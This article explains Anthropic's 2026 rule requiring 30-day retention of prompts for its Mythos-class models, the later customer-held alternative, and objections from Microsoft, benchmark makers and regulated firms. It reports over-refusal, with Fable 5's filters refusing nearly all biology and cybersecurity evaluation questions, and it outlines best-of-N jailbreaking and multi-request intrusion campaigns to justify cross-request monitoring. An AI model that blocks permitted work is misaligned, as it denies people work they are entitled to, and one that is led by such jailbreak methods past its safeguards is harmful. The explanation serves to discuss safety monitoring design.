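# Anthropic's 30-day data retention rule for enterprise customers and its replacement

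## What zero data retention is, and what happened between June and November 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude family of AI models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the condition that every prompt and answer be kept for 30 days, either by Anthropic or by the cloud company through which the customer reached the model. This condition (the June rule, from here on) applied even to business customers with zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the AI company does not keep a customer's prompts and answers after processing them, apart from stated exceptions. On 1 September, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic acknowledged that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the models difficult to use on these terms. It announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards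 (EFS), in which the customer's own cloud account holds the records and automated monitoring checks them. Several headlines then wrongly reported that the June rule had ended. It is still the default, but some customers now have an alternative.

### What a business sends, and who ordinarily keeps it

A business that uses Claude sends the model a prompt and gets back an answer. The prompt may be a one-line question, but in commercial use it often includes a contract to summarise, a spreadsheet, several files of source code, or the results of an agent's last ten steps. Much of this traffic comes from the customer's own software, which calls the model through an API (a programming interface) instead of a chat window and may do so thousands of times a day.

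Customers can buy access to the model directly from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and who holds any records depends on which service they use. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, part of its developer documentation, lists the company as the data processor (the party that handles data on the customer's behalf) for its own API, Claude Platform on Amazon's cloud, one of two versions on Google Cloud, and Microsoft Foundry. For Amazon Bedrock and the other Google Cloud version, which Google manages, the cloud provider is the processor, and records stay in the provider's environment.

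Without a special agreement, Anthropic stores API prompts and answers and deletes them within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?* It keeps them longer where the law requires it or where it needs them to enforce its Usage Policy, which lists what customers may not do with Claude. If an automated classifier flags a conversation as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. It keeps feedback that users submit for five years.

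Products that let people return to old conversations work differently because they have to store those conversations. Anthropic keeps Enterprise plan data indefinitely unless the customer sets a retention period. When a user deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from its back-end storage within 30 days, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same period for consumers.

Thirty-day retention is common elsewhere too. OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse, according to Physea Labs' *How long do vendors keep your data*, which cites OpenAI's documentation.

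Anthropic's pages differ slightly on how long it keeps data by default. In its developer documentation, Anthropic says it does not retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. On its page for business customers, it says it deletes data "within 30 days". Both can be true if 30 days is an upper limit and Anthropic often deletes data sooner, but customers would get different ideas of what happens to their data depending on which page they read.

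### What ZDR removes, and what it leaves

Under ZDR, Anthropic keeps no copy of the prompt or the answer "at rest", meaning in lasting storage, once the API has returned its response. The text still passes through the machines that run the model, and ZDR allows short-lived copies in memory. Prompt caching, for example, holds a processed form of earlier text so that the model doesn't have to process it again. Anthropic considers this compatible with ZDR because the cache expires and the company then deletes it.

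Anthropic must approve ZDR separately for each organisation, so a company with three accounts has to ask three times.

Anthropic reserves the right on its privacy page to store ZDR customers' prompts and answers where it must to comply with the law or "combat misuse or harm". It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which are automated programs that score traffic for signs of prohibited use. If a classifier flags a conversation, the two-year limit for flagged content applies to ZDR customers as it does to everyone else. Anthropic could therefore already keep ZDR conversations that looked dangerous when they took place, and the June rule extended retention to all the others.

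ZDR applies to eligible parts of the API and, with separate approval, to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It does not cover the chat interfaces of the Team and Enterprise plans, the consumer plans, or Claude for Excel. Some API features cannot work without storing data. Batch processing, in which a customer submits many requests to run later, involves 29 days of retention; the code execution tool keeps data in its containers for up to 30 days; and uploaded files stay until the customer deletes them or they expire. In most cases ZDR customers can still use these features, but Anthropic treats doing so as choosing to forgo ZDR for that data.

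### Mythos, Fable and the Covered Model label

"Mythos-class" is Anthropic's name for its most capable models, which it sells as Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the two share one underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly against misuse in hacking and biology. Only approved partners can use Mythos, while Fable is on general sale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months before Fable's release, Anthropic had thought a model of this kind so disruptive that only a handful of organisations could have it.

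The retention duty applies to models that Anthropic designates as Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines these as models whose capabilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk if misused. Once Anthropic lists a model, the data rules apply to it on every platform that offers it. By late November the list had six entries, all Mythos-class: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (designated on 9 June), Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (31 August), and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November). Every other Claude model stays under the customer's existing terms.

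Anthropic's stated reason for the rule is that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. The rule directly affected only organisations that had ZDR and wanted the new models. Nothing changed for users of consumer plans and ordinary business chat products, or for API customers without ZDR, because their data was already being stored.

Such an organisation did not have to give up ZDR altogether. On Anthropic's own platform, it could switch on 30-day retention for one workspace, a subdivision of its account, and keep ZDR in the rest. On Microsoft Foundry, it had to set up a separate Azure subscription. If it did neither and called Fable 5, the API returned an error message with an instruction to enable data retention. It could also keep using older Claude models under its existing contract.

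Anthropic ordinarily deletes API prompts and answers within 30 days. For Covered Models, it keeps them for "at least 30 days" before automatic deletion. A safety investigation or a legal duty can extend the period.

### Timeline

The list below includes the disappearance of both models in the second half of June, which resulted from a US government order on exports and had nothing to do with data retention.

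- 9 June: Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the June rule took effect.
- 10 June: Microsoft restricted its internal use of the new models, a step that CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* links to the rule.
- 12 June: The US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from supplying either model to any foreign national, and the company switched both off for all users, as Fortune (2026) reported.
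- 30 June: The department lifted the controls, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).
- 1 July: Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5, an event covered by Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.
- 14 August: Anthropic published a Risk Report, its own assessment of the dangers from its models.
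- 19 August: OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for checking related interactions without giving its staff access to the content, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported.
- 20 August: Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let business customers hold the required records in their own cloud, a plan that Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, examined six days later.
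- 1 September: Anthropic announced EFS; on the same day, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the general release of Fable 5.1.
- 9 November: Anthropic added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to the list of Covered Models.
- 23 November: Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers in a public beta, a date given by Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

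### What Anthropic rolled back, and what it did not

CX Today reported that Anthropic had dropped the requirement. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) correctly describes the change as a softening.

Anthropic kept the June rule. The 24 November version repeats the June retention paragraph, changing only the title of a linked article. Thirty days remained the default minimum for every Covered Model on every platform. In November, after the September announcement, the rule also came to cover the two 5.2 models. Anthropic lists all three Fable models as requiring retention by default in Claude Code as well.

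Anthropic added a section to the November page that describes two alternatives for organisations whose privacy or regulatory obligations make it difficult to let Anthropic hold the data.

The first, interim ZDR, is temporary permission to use the Fable models with ZDR until EFS arrives. It is the only one of the two under which nobody has to store the conversations. It covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 but not the Mythos models, and only for a customer's own internal business applications, although certain products built on Claude may pass the option on to their own eligible business customers. Anthropic may change or withdraw the permission, including in response to misuse. Classifiers still screen each request as it comes in.

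Under EFS, the lasting alternative, a record of the conversations is kept in storage that the customer controls. Anthropic calls this arrangement "EFS ZDR", and its documentation explains that "not stored" means not stored by Anthropic. Zero data retention in the company's announcements can therefore mean either that no record is kept or that Anthropic doesn't keep one. Popular AI wrote of the plan in August that moving a mandatory copy to another place does not abolish it.

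| Arrangement | Who holds the records | Models | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day default | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform | All Covered Models | All commercial customers for Fable; approved partners for Mythos |
| Older ZDR contract | Nobody, apart from the stated exceptions | Claude models that are not Covered Models, unless Anthropic expressly authorises more | Customers that Anthropic approves |
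| Interim ZDR | Nobody, apart from the stated exceptions | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Eligible customers, for internal applications and a limited time |
| EFS | The customer, in its own cloud account | Covered Models | Eligible customers, in public beta |

Anthropic decides which organisations are eligible. It or the cloud provider contacts them, and others can apply through a form. By October, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* addressed the rule only to ZDR organisations that had not received such a notice. Those organisations had the same choice as in June, which was to accept retention in some part of the account or stay with other Claude models.

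In the latest available documentation, from 4 December, the default is unchanged, but Anthropic now calls the older contract "Legacy ZDR" and lists EFS beside it as an arrangement open to eligible organisations. Covered Models still require 30-day retention, and Legacy ZDR is still unavailable for them without Anthropic's express authorisation. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the beta opened on Anthropic's own platform, Amazon's cloud and Google's cloud, with support for Microsoft Foundry still to come. A ZDR customer that reached Claude through Microsoft therefore still needed interim ZDR to use Fable without the 30-day rule.

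## Anthropic's case for keeping every prompt and answer for 30 days

Anthropic put the June rule into its contracts as well as its help pages. Section F of its *Service Specific Terms*, which form part of its commercial agreements, allows the company to keep and review prompts, answers "and other data" about a customer's use of Covered Models. The section also overrides any earlier zero-retention promise Anthropic made to the customer. An earlier version of the terms had no such section.

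A company that had negotiated zero retention lost it for any traffic it sent to a Mythos-class model and could not opt out, according to the research firm Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026). That was true of the standard terms, but Amazon Bedrock customers that needed zero retention for compliance reasons could ask their account manager about an exception. Amazon would decide on exceptions for each account and model together with the model's developer.

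Anthropic already kept consumer conversations for safety purposes, so the rule did not change consumer plans. It affected only zero data retention (ZDR) customers, and Anthropic could not examine most of their past traffic.

### Attacks spread over many requests

Anthropic's argument begins with the abilities that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5, some of which are as useful to an attacker as to a legitimate customer. Anthropic relies on extra safeguards to make Fable fit for general sale. When a prompt touches on hacking, biology or chemistry, Fable's classifiers can block it and pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to Forrester, Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions. Someone who gets past the safeguards has something close to Mythos, and Forrester predicted that security teams would soon be sharing prompts that do this.

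A filter that judges one request at a time can miss an attack that consists of many. Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, and a best-of-N attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of the same prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation has a chance *p* of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a filter that stops 199 out of 200 attempts, an attacker who sends 500 variations succeeds about 92% of the time. Real variations resemble one another, so the true figure could be much lower, but repeated attempts still improve the attacker's chances. The variation that succeeds looks like an acceptable request when the filter checks it alone, while 500 near-copies from one account are much easier to recognise as an attack.

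Anthropic makes the same point about larger operations, citing its own earlier reports on state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. An intruder might ask for help listing the machines on a network, then for a script that tests passwords, then for help sorting a large set of files. System administrators ask for all of these too. The requests look suspicious only when someone reads them in sequence, and may not even then if the intruder has split them among several accounts.

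The argument also applies to stolen credentials. A thief who has a customer's API key sends requests under the customer's name, and any one of them may be unremarkable. The sign of theft is a change from the customer's normal behaviour, such as a payroll company's account starting to look for software vulnerabilities at night. To notice the change, a monitoring system needs some record of what was normal.

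Anthropic concludes that it has to keep prompts and answers for a time so that its classifiers can analyse them together. This also explains why it wanted to keep all traffic. Under ZDR, it could already keep conversations that its classifiers had flagged, including a best-of-N attacker's failed attempts if they set off the classifiers. The rule adds most when no single request sets off a classifier, because ZDR would have erased those requests.

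At launch, Anthropic also said it expected the records to help it find new kinds of jailbreak and reduce false positives (harmless requests that the filters stop by mistake), SecurityBrief Asia reported. Customers stood to gain from fewer false positives too, because Anthropic had tuned Fable's filters cautiously and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch legitimate work.

Anthropic's reasoning supports keeping records for some period, but not specifically for 30 days. The company described its approach only as "conservative". Thirty days is its ordinary limit for API data, which may be the whole explanation. Forrester observed that the period also matches the one in a White House executive order under which AI companies voluntarily share frontier models with the government before release, and warned that safety monitoring and government visibility were now closely related ideas. But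 the order concerns access to models, not customers' records, and Forrester offered no evidence that it had influenced Anthropic's rule.

The argument has a larger gap. If monitoring has to compare many requests, somebody must keep them, but it doesn't follow that Anthropic must.

### What customers had to switch on

ZDR customers that wanted Fable 5 had to change a setting, which depended on where they bought access. The last column shows who would hold the records, according to Anthropic in June.

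| Route | What a ZDR customer had to do | Where the records would be, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own platform, including Claude Platform on AWS | Turn on retention for a workspace | With Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | Set the account or project to a data-sharing mode | In the customer's AWS environment |
| Google Cloud | Accept a safety addendum for each project and enable sharing | In the customer's Google Cloud environment |
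| Microsoft Foundry | Use an Azure subscription without ZDR | With Anthropic |

Claude Code followed the setting of the account it ran in. For Enterprise customers that used Claude Code with ZDR, Anthropic was adding a control that let the account's primary owner change the setting. It also offered to set up a separate test organisation for those who preferred to leave their main one unchanged.

Bedrock had the most elaborate system. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, lets customers choose a retention mode for an account or for a single project within it. The June version of AWS's *Data retention* listed four modes. With `none`, AWS stored nothing. With `default`, it followed the model's own policy but shared nothing with the model's developer. With `provider_data_share`, it could keep the data and share it with the developer. With `inherit`, the next level up determined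 the mode. AWS checked the project's setting first, then the account's, then the model's. Each model accepted only certain modes. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 accepted only `provider_data_share`, so customers on any other mode couldn't use them.

Choosing that mode did not affect requests to Opus 4.8 from the same project, which stayed with AWS. This held even when Fable's classifiers blocked a request and Opus, the older model, answered it instead, because AWS applied Opus's rules to the answer. An administrator could also forbid the sharing mode across a whole organisation.

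The setting could still confuse customers. On 1 July, when Fable 5 came back after the export order, the Japanese IT company Classmethod called it successfully from an American data region. A call from Tokyo failed with an error about the `default` retention mode, according to Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Classmethod could not identify the cause, but it was probably that the setting applies to each region separately, as AWS later documented.

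Google asked for consent once per project, and the person who gave it needed authority to bind the organisation. Under Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, the new instructions applied regardless of the customer's earlier choices. Google promised 30 days' notice before bringing any other generally available feature under the addendum.

Foundry was simpler because Anthropic already ran the service, as Microsoft had told customers before June. Microsoft also explained that its zero-retention guarantee for OpenAI's models on Azure did not cover Claude.

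### Whether the records left the customer's cloud

For Bedrock customers, where the records were kept mattered more than the 30 days. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), prompts and answers had stayed inside AWS with every earlier model on the service, and the model's developer never saw them, which is how many companies got Bedrock through legal review. AWS's terms already allowed it to keep Bedrock traffic for up to 30 days to detect abuse, so the new question was whether Anthropic would receive that data.

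Anthropic told Bedrock customers on its help page in June that retained data "stays in your AWS environment". AWS, however, said in its launch post that once customers opted in, their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". In a shorter notice on the same day, AWS (2026) described Bedrock as a service that keeps data within AWS infrastructure, but that notice was a general comparison of two ways to buy Claude and didn't mention retention, so it counts for little against the launch post's explicit warning.

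The two companies' accounts could both be true if the files sat in AWS storage and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read them there. Securosis, a cloud security firm, suggested this in its critique *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* and complained that neither company had given a clear written answer.

ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded a clause that AWS added on 9 June, requiring customers who used certain Anthropic models to agree that AWS could pass their content and its metadata to Anthropic, which would check them for abuse. AWS's documentation for the two models also described prompts and answers as shared with Anthropic and kept for up to 30 days. Anthropic also changed its own contract, which had previously assured customers, without qualification, that offering Claude through Amazon and Google gave it no access to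 their content there. The newer version makes that assurance subject to Section F, under which Anthropic processes Covered Model data from those platforms.

The reports that data would leave Amazon's boundary correctly described what customers had to agree to in June. Anthropic's help page may have been accurate about where some copy of the files was stored, but a reader who wanted to know whether Anthropic could see the data would have drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The documents do not show how much content AWS actually sent over the summer.

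AWS then changed the arrangement, and from September Anthropic's description of Bedrock was correct. AWS removed the transfer clause from its terms on 1 September, as ConductAtlas recorded. For Fable 5.1, it introduced a mode called `aws_review`, in which AWS keeps the records itself and its own staff do any human review. By November, AWS had labelled the old sharing mode "legacy" and stated that Bedrock "does not share your content with model providers today". Customers who had chosen the sharing mode in June could leave it in place, and AWS would treat their data as it did under `aws_review`.

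AWS was less consistent about what its own reviewers may read. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* limits human review to traffic that a classifier has flagged, but on its data retention page, AWS reserves the right to review any request to these models.

On Google Cloud, the records stayed with Google, but Anthropic had access to them. According to the August version of Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, Google logs every prompt and response for these models for up to 30 days, in the customer's selected region. Customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also had to enable sharing with Anthropic. Google Cloud still listed that requirement in November, but didn't specify whether Anthropic receives a copy of the logs or reads them where they are. It had previously described the automated checks as run by Google alone, but by November it said the model providers run them too.

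Anthropic's phrase "your GCP environment" (GCP is Google Cloud Platform) therefore overstated the customer's control. Google stores such logs "inside the customer's environment" for a restricted version of its own Gemini model, but for Claude it commits only to the region where they are stored. By July, Anthropic had shortened its wording to "stays in GCP".

### Who could read the records, and for how long

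At launch, Anthropic promised not to train new Claude models on the retained data or use it for any purpose unrelated to safety. It also promised to log all human access and to delete the data after 30 days "in almost all cases". That phrase drew suspicion in the Hacker News discussion *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, started by the user lebovic.

The training promise meant that a customer's contracts would not be used to train the next Claude model, but the customer could not assume that Anthropic would never use them to improve its safety filters. Improving the filters is a safety purpose, and Anthropic had named fewer false positives as one of the aims of retention.

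Anthropic soon rewrote some of the details on the help page. The new wording was in place by July and was still there in October.

| | 10 June | July and October |
|---|---|---|
| When staff may read a conversation | When systems flag it for "potential serious harm", or when the customer asks in writing | Through "a controlled access path", for example when systems flag it for "potential harm" |
| Who may read it | A small set of approved reviewers | The same |
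| Taking data out | The reviewers' software blocks export, copying and downloading | No mention |
| Record of access | A log that reviewers cannot suppress or alter | The same |
| Reasons to keep data past 30 days | A safety investigation or a legal duty | An automated flag or a legal duty |

The June version was the stronger commitment. It named two situations in which staff could read a conversation, while the later version gives one example and leaves room for others. Anthropic may well have kept the export block and just stopped mentioning it, but customers lost a public statement they could hold the company to.

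The change to the last row has the most practical effect. An investigation presumably begins when somebody decides to open one, whereas a flag is automatic, and classifiers make mistakes. In November, Anthropic still referred to "a safety investigation" on its separate page about Covered Models, so the two pages gave different exceptions.

Some coverage of the rule, including Inbenta's *Microsoft Bars Employees from Claude Fable 5 Over Anthropic Data Retention Rules*, also said that Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years. That is correct, but two years is Anthropic's general limit for flagged content, and it applied to ZDR customers before June. A legitimate security company whose work resembles an attack therefore already had reason to worry about it. It is unclear whether a request that Fable's filters pass to Opus 4.8 counts as flagged for this purpose. If it does, the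 exception would cover far more than the "rare cases" Anthropic describes.

For the technical design, Anthropic referred customers to a white paper on its Trust Center, where it publishes security documents. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* gives the title as *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Retention and Review*. Anthropic said the paper set out the privacy controls and the threat model (who might attack a system and how) for the retained data. According to Forrester, the paper described the data's uses and safeguards and stated when Anthropic keeps data beyond 30 days. Anthropic still linked to the paper in July but had dropped the link from its help page by October.

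The published controls mainly guard against employees reading or taking records without good reason. An export block makes theft harder, and a log that reviewers can't edit makes it more likely that someone will notice misuse. Neither helps if a court orders Anthropic to hand over the records, a risk that exists only because Anthropic keeps them.

Eligible organisations could add two further protections. Audit logs showed them when Anthropic had accessed their data, and customer-managed encryption keys meant that others could read the stored records only if the customer granted access. Google does not encrypt its abuse-monitoring logs with customers' keys, so a business that used Fable through Google Cloud had no such control over the records that the rule required.

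### The endorsements from Databricks and Stripe

When the help page first appeared on 9 June, it included statements of support from two chief information security officers. A copy that lebovic shared that day preserves them.

Fermin Serna of the data company Databricks wrote that his firm strongly supported Anthropic's effort to bring "this new class of safeguards to the industry". Matthew Kemmelhar of the payments company Stripe argued that as AI gets better at finding security vulnerabilities, it becomes more important to make sure people use that ability for defence. He credited Anthropic with "setting a strong standard for Mythos" by being open about how it handles and retains data.

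These endorsements are some evidence in Anthropic's favor, because security chiefs would normally object to a supplier keeping their company's data, and both firms handle sensitive information for others. But neither officer addressed the contested question of whether Anthropic needed to hold every conversation for 30 days to catch misuse. Kemmelhar praised transparency, and a company can be transparent about a policy that its customers dislike. Serna noted that Anthropic's models help Databricks serve its own customers, so his company had a commercial interest in their release. Neither mentioned having given up a ZDR agreement to use the new models. Anthropic had removed both statements from the page by 10 June.

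## The customers' case against records held by the AI company

In June, Stripe had praised Anthropic's openness about data retention. In September it welcomed the replacement, EFS, saying in a statement published by Anthropic that EFS would "enable us to use covered frontier models" while the conversation logs stayed in Stripe's own Amazon account. This suggests that the June terms didn't suit Stripe's work, though it doesn't prove that Stripe had avoided Fable 5 over the summer.

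A customer could object to the June rule without distrusting Anthropic. Much of what a business puts into a prompt belongs to somebody else, such as a client or a patient, and the business has usually made them a promise about who will hold it. If Anthropic keeps a copy, the business may have broken that promise even if nobody opens the file. Access logs and export blocks make misuse less likely, but they don't answer this objection because Anthropic still holds the copy.

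### Microsoft's limit on its own staff

Microsoft, the best-known objector, was also selling the model. On 10 June, the day after the release, Warren (2026) reported for The Verge, in *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns*, that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5. The model was missing from the menu in internal versions of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant. Staff could still choose every other Claude model because those ran with ZDR.

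Warren reported that Microsoft's lawyers were reviewing Anthropic's new retention requirements, mainly over concerns about customer data and confidential information. It was not clear whether they would approve the model. Warren relied on unnamed sources, and Microsoft did not comment before publication. Babu's Reuters report that day repeated Warren's account in The Verge and got no immediate response from either company, so the case rests on a single report. Okemwa, in *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, described Microsoft's limit on employee access as a temporary ban. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) said that the lawyers were still assessing the risks and that the limit was not an outright ban.

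Meanwhile, Microsoft was offering Fable 5 to its customers. GitHub (2026) put it on sale on launch day, and Microsoft suggested in its announcement that customers use it to review contracts, draft legal motions and weigh credit risk. Microsoft had different responsibilities as a seller and as a buyer, which helps reconcile the two positions. A seller can leave the decision to the buyer, and GitHub did so by keeping the model off by default for business plans and treating an administrator's decision to enable it as acceptance of the retention terms. As a buyer, Microsoft had to answer for data its customers had entrusted to it. Still, it was recommending the model for confidential legal work while its own lawyers were deciding whether staff could use it with confidential information.

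Microsoft also had other reasons to use less Claude. Okemwa reports that the company was ending its employees' Claude Code licences on 30 June, to move staff to GitHub's equivalent and perhaps to save money. But these reasons don't explain the limit on Fable 5 very well, since staff kept all the other Claude models in Copilot.

There appears to be no public report of what the lawyers decided. The US export order took Fable 5 offline for everyone on 12 June, so the question mattered little in practice until July. In September, GitHub (2026) announced that approved enterprise customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ZDR until the end of the year, after which they would need EFS. Such an exemption would have met the reported objection, but the announcement concerned GitHub's customers and did not mention Microsoft's own staff.

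The June rule also affected businesses with no ZDR contract of their own, such as Copilot subscribers. Other Claude models in Copilot ran under ZDR, so a two-person company that subscribed had this protection without negotiating for it, but lost it when using Fable 5. GitHub told subscribers in its June announcement that Anthropic would keep their data for "up to 30 days" and then delete it, although 30 days was Anthropic's minimum.

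### Source code and product designs

A company whose value lies in its code or designs has its own secrets to protect. The law generally protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can usually share it with a supplier bound to confidentiality without losing that protection, but each extra copy could also leak, and a leaked secret can't be made secret again.

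Coding agents can make the copy very large. An agent that repairs a program reads files, runs tests and sends the growing history back to the model at each step. A month of prompts may therefore contain much of a company's codebase, with some files stored many times. CX Today says that agents working across internal documents and software repositories can expose much more than a chatbot does.

Two companies that sell coding agents described their customers' concerns in the statements Anthropic published in September. Factory called its customers' code and data "some of their most valuable intellectual property". Cognition said that companies' trust in its agents depends on their work staying private. Both companies were endorsing EFS on Anthropic's page, so their statements are good evidence of what such customers wanted but don't show how many had refused the June terms.

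### The ARC Prize Foundation's private questions

The ARC Prize Foundation is a nonprofit that publishes ARC-AGI, a series of tests of whether AI models can solve kinds of puzzle that are new to them. A stored prompt could spoil these tests. In its testing policy, ARC Prize calls it a core design principle that the test taker "must not know what the test will be".

This is hard to guarantee when the test taker runs on another company's computers. ARC Prize publishes some of its tasks and restricts others to a few trusted parties for a competition. It tests commercial models on another set, called Semi-Private because it has to send the questions to the companies that make the models. It requires a ZDR agreement from each company. It accepts that some questions may still leak over time, so it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It also compares scores on the public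 and Semi-Private tasks, because a narrowing gap can be a sign that the hidden questions have leaked.

Fable 5 could not meet the ZDR condition. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the foundation declined to run its verified tests on the model and said it would post the results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

Anthropic had promised not to train new models on retained data, which rules out the most damaging use of the questions. But outsiders are supposed to be able to trust a benchmark result without taking the tested company's word, and Anthropic has an interest in its own score. Deleting the questions after 30 days wouldn't help much either, because it wouldn't undo a leak that had already happened.

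The refusal was also bad for safety, because independent tests are one way for the public to learn what a new model can do. In July, the foundation published verified results for Opus 5, another Anthropic model, which was not subject to the June rule. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* cites ARC Prize as the source for a score of around 20% by "Fable-class" models on the same test. It is unclear whether that figure came from private questions, so it doesn't show whether the foundation had found a way round the problem.

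*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some other evaluators withheld their proprietary prompts because of the rule, but Artificial Analysis and Vals AI both published scores for Fable 5. The article gives more space to another obstacle, the model's safety filters. Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The retention rule mattered much less to testers using public questions than to those whose questions had to stay secret, for whom it was decisive.

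### Law firms, banks and hospitals

Regulated firms have the most detailed objection, because outside rules limit what they can agree to. Anthropic acknowledged in September that many of its customers work under rules about who may see "privileged legal material, non-public information, drug-safety reports", and have their own staff trained and cleared for that work.

Legal privilege lets a client keep communications with a lawyer out of court proceedings, but the client can lose it if the material reaches outsiders. Using a supplier bound to confidentiality doesn't normally forfeit privilege, but the law firm still has to know what the supplier does with the text. Lutkus (2026), in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, cites the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.1, which requires lawyers to understand the risks of the technology they use. He argues that a lawyer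 who uses Fable 5 for privileged work has to do so knowing that Anthropic keeps the data.

In finance, the danger is that someone will trade on what they read. A bank that advises on a merger knows about it before the market does, so it limits who can see the documents and has to be able to account for everyone with access. A reviewer at Anthropic would be one more person with access, whom the bank had not chosen and could not supervise. The Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks, worked with Anthropic on this problem. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes the center's chief executive, Scott DePasquale, as saying that eight members wanted to define, among other things, "who holds the data, who holds the keys" and when a person may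 look.

HIPAA, the US law that protects medical records, lets suppliers hold those records under a contract called a business associate agreement. This weakens the health-data objection raised by Lutkus, who names HIPAA among the duties that make the difference between limited and zero retention critical. Anthropic offers such an agreement, and in its developer documentation it tells health organisations that use its HIPAA arrangement that "you do not also need ZDR" (zero data retention). The arrangement relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs and doesn't require immediate deletion.

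By late November, however, it still did not cover Claude Code or the version of Anthropic's platform sold through Amazon's cloud. Customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform had to rely on those companies' compliance terms. Anthropic applies its two-year limit for flagged text here too. A hospital could therefore lawfully accept 30-day retention in some settings, but it would have to check which product each team was using.

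The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, applies to personal data and allows outside suppliers to store it under a suitable contract, for a stated purpose and a limited time. CX Today therefore goes too far in reporting that storing proprietary data "violates" the GDPR. The law does cause difficulty for a software company that handles personal data for its customers, because the company needs their authorisation before it passes the data to another processor. If they have given a general authorisation, the company must still tell them about each new processor so that they can object.

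Anthropic gave much the same account of why firms struggled to add another "trusted data vendor". Firms have to notify all of their customers, update contracts, and meet internal requirements for storing and auditing sensitive data. How much of this applied depended on how a firm bought Claude. A direct customer with ZDR already had a contract with Anthropic and had approved the company to process text but not to store it. A bank that used Claude through Amazon Bedrock might have assessed only Amazon. The data-sharing mode that AWS required for Fable 5 could then mean a full review of Anthropic as a new supplier.

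The effects could also reach firms that never chose Fable 5. Forrester warned that any supplier could switch on a Mythos-class model overnight, before its customers had assessed the model. A law firm might refuse the June terms and then find that its document-search company had accepted them. Forrester advised businesses to treat suppliers that use Fable 5 as higher-risk and to write explicit AI and data duties into their contracts. For new purchases, it recommended requiring suppliers to disclose which models they use and where the data goes.

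Help Net Security concludes that customers objected only to who carried out the review, not to review itself. This fits the banks, which monitor their own staff and wanted similar monitoring for AI agents. But it leaves out the problems with storage, which would have remained even if no Anthropic employee could read the records. The conclusion also relies on the firms that helped design EFS, and Help Net Security itself notes that these were a self-selected group of large buyers.

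### What the June protections could prevent

A theft of records from Anthropic could expose many companies at once. An intruder who can read everything on Anthropic's systems for *d* days gets about *d* days of conversations under ZDR and about 30 + *d* days under 30-day retention. The proportional increase is largest for short break-ins. A one-day break-in exposes about 31 days of conversations instead of one, while a three-month break-in exposes only about a third more than it would under ZDR. Automatic deletion keeps the records from accumulating indefinitely, and Anthropic promised to notify customers of a breach as their existing agreements required.

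Customer-managed keys, where a customer had them, would stop a thief who copied only the files. They give less protection against someone who takes over the monitoring system. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, another article in The Batch, points out that software has to decrypt the text to scan it, wherever it is stored.

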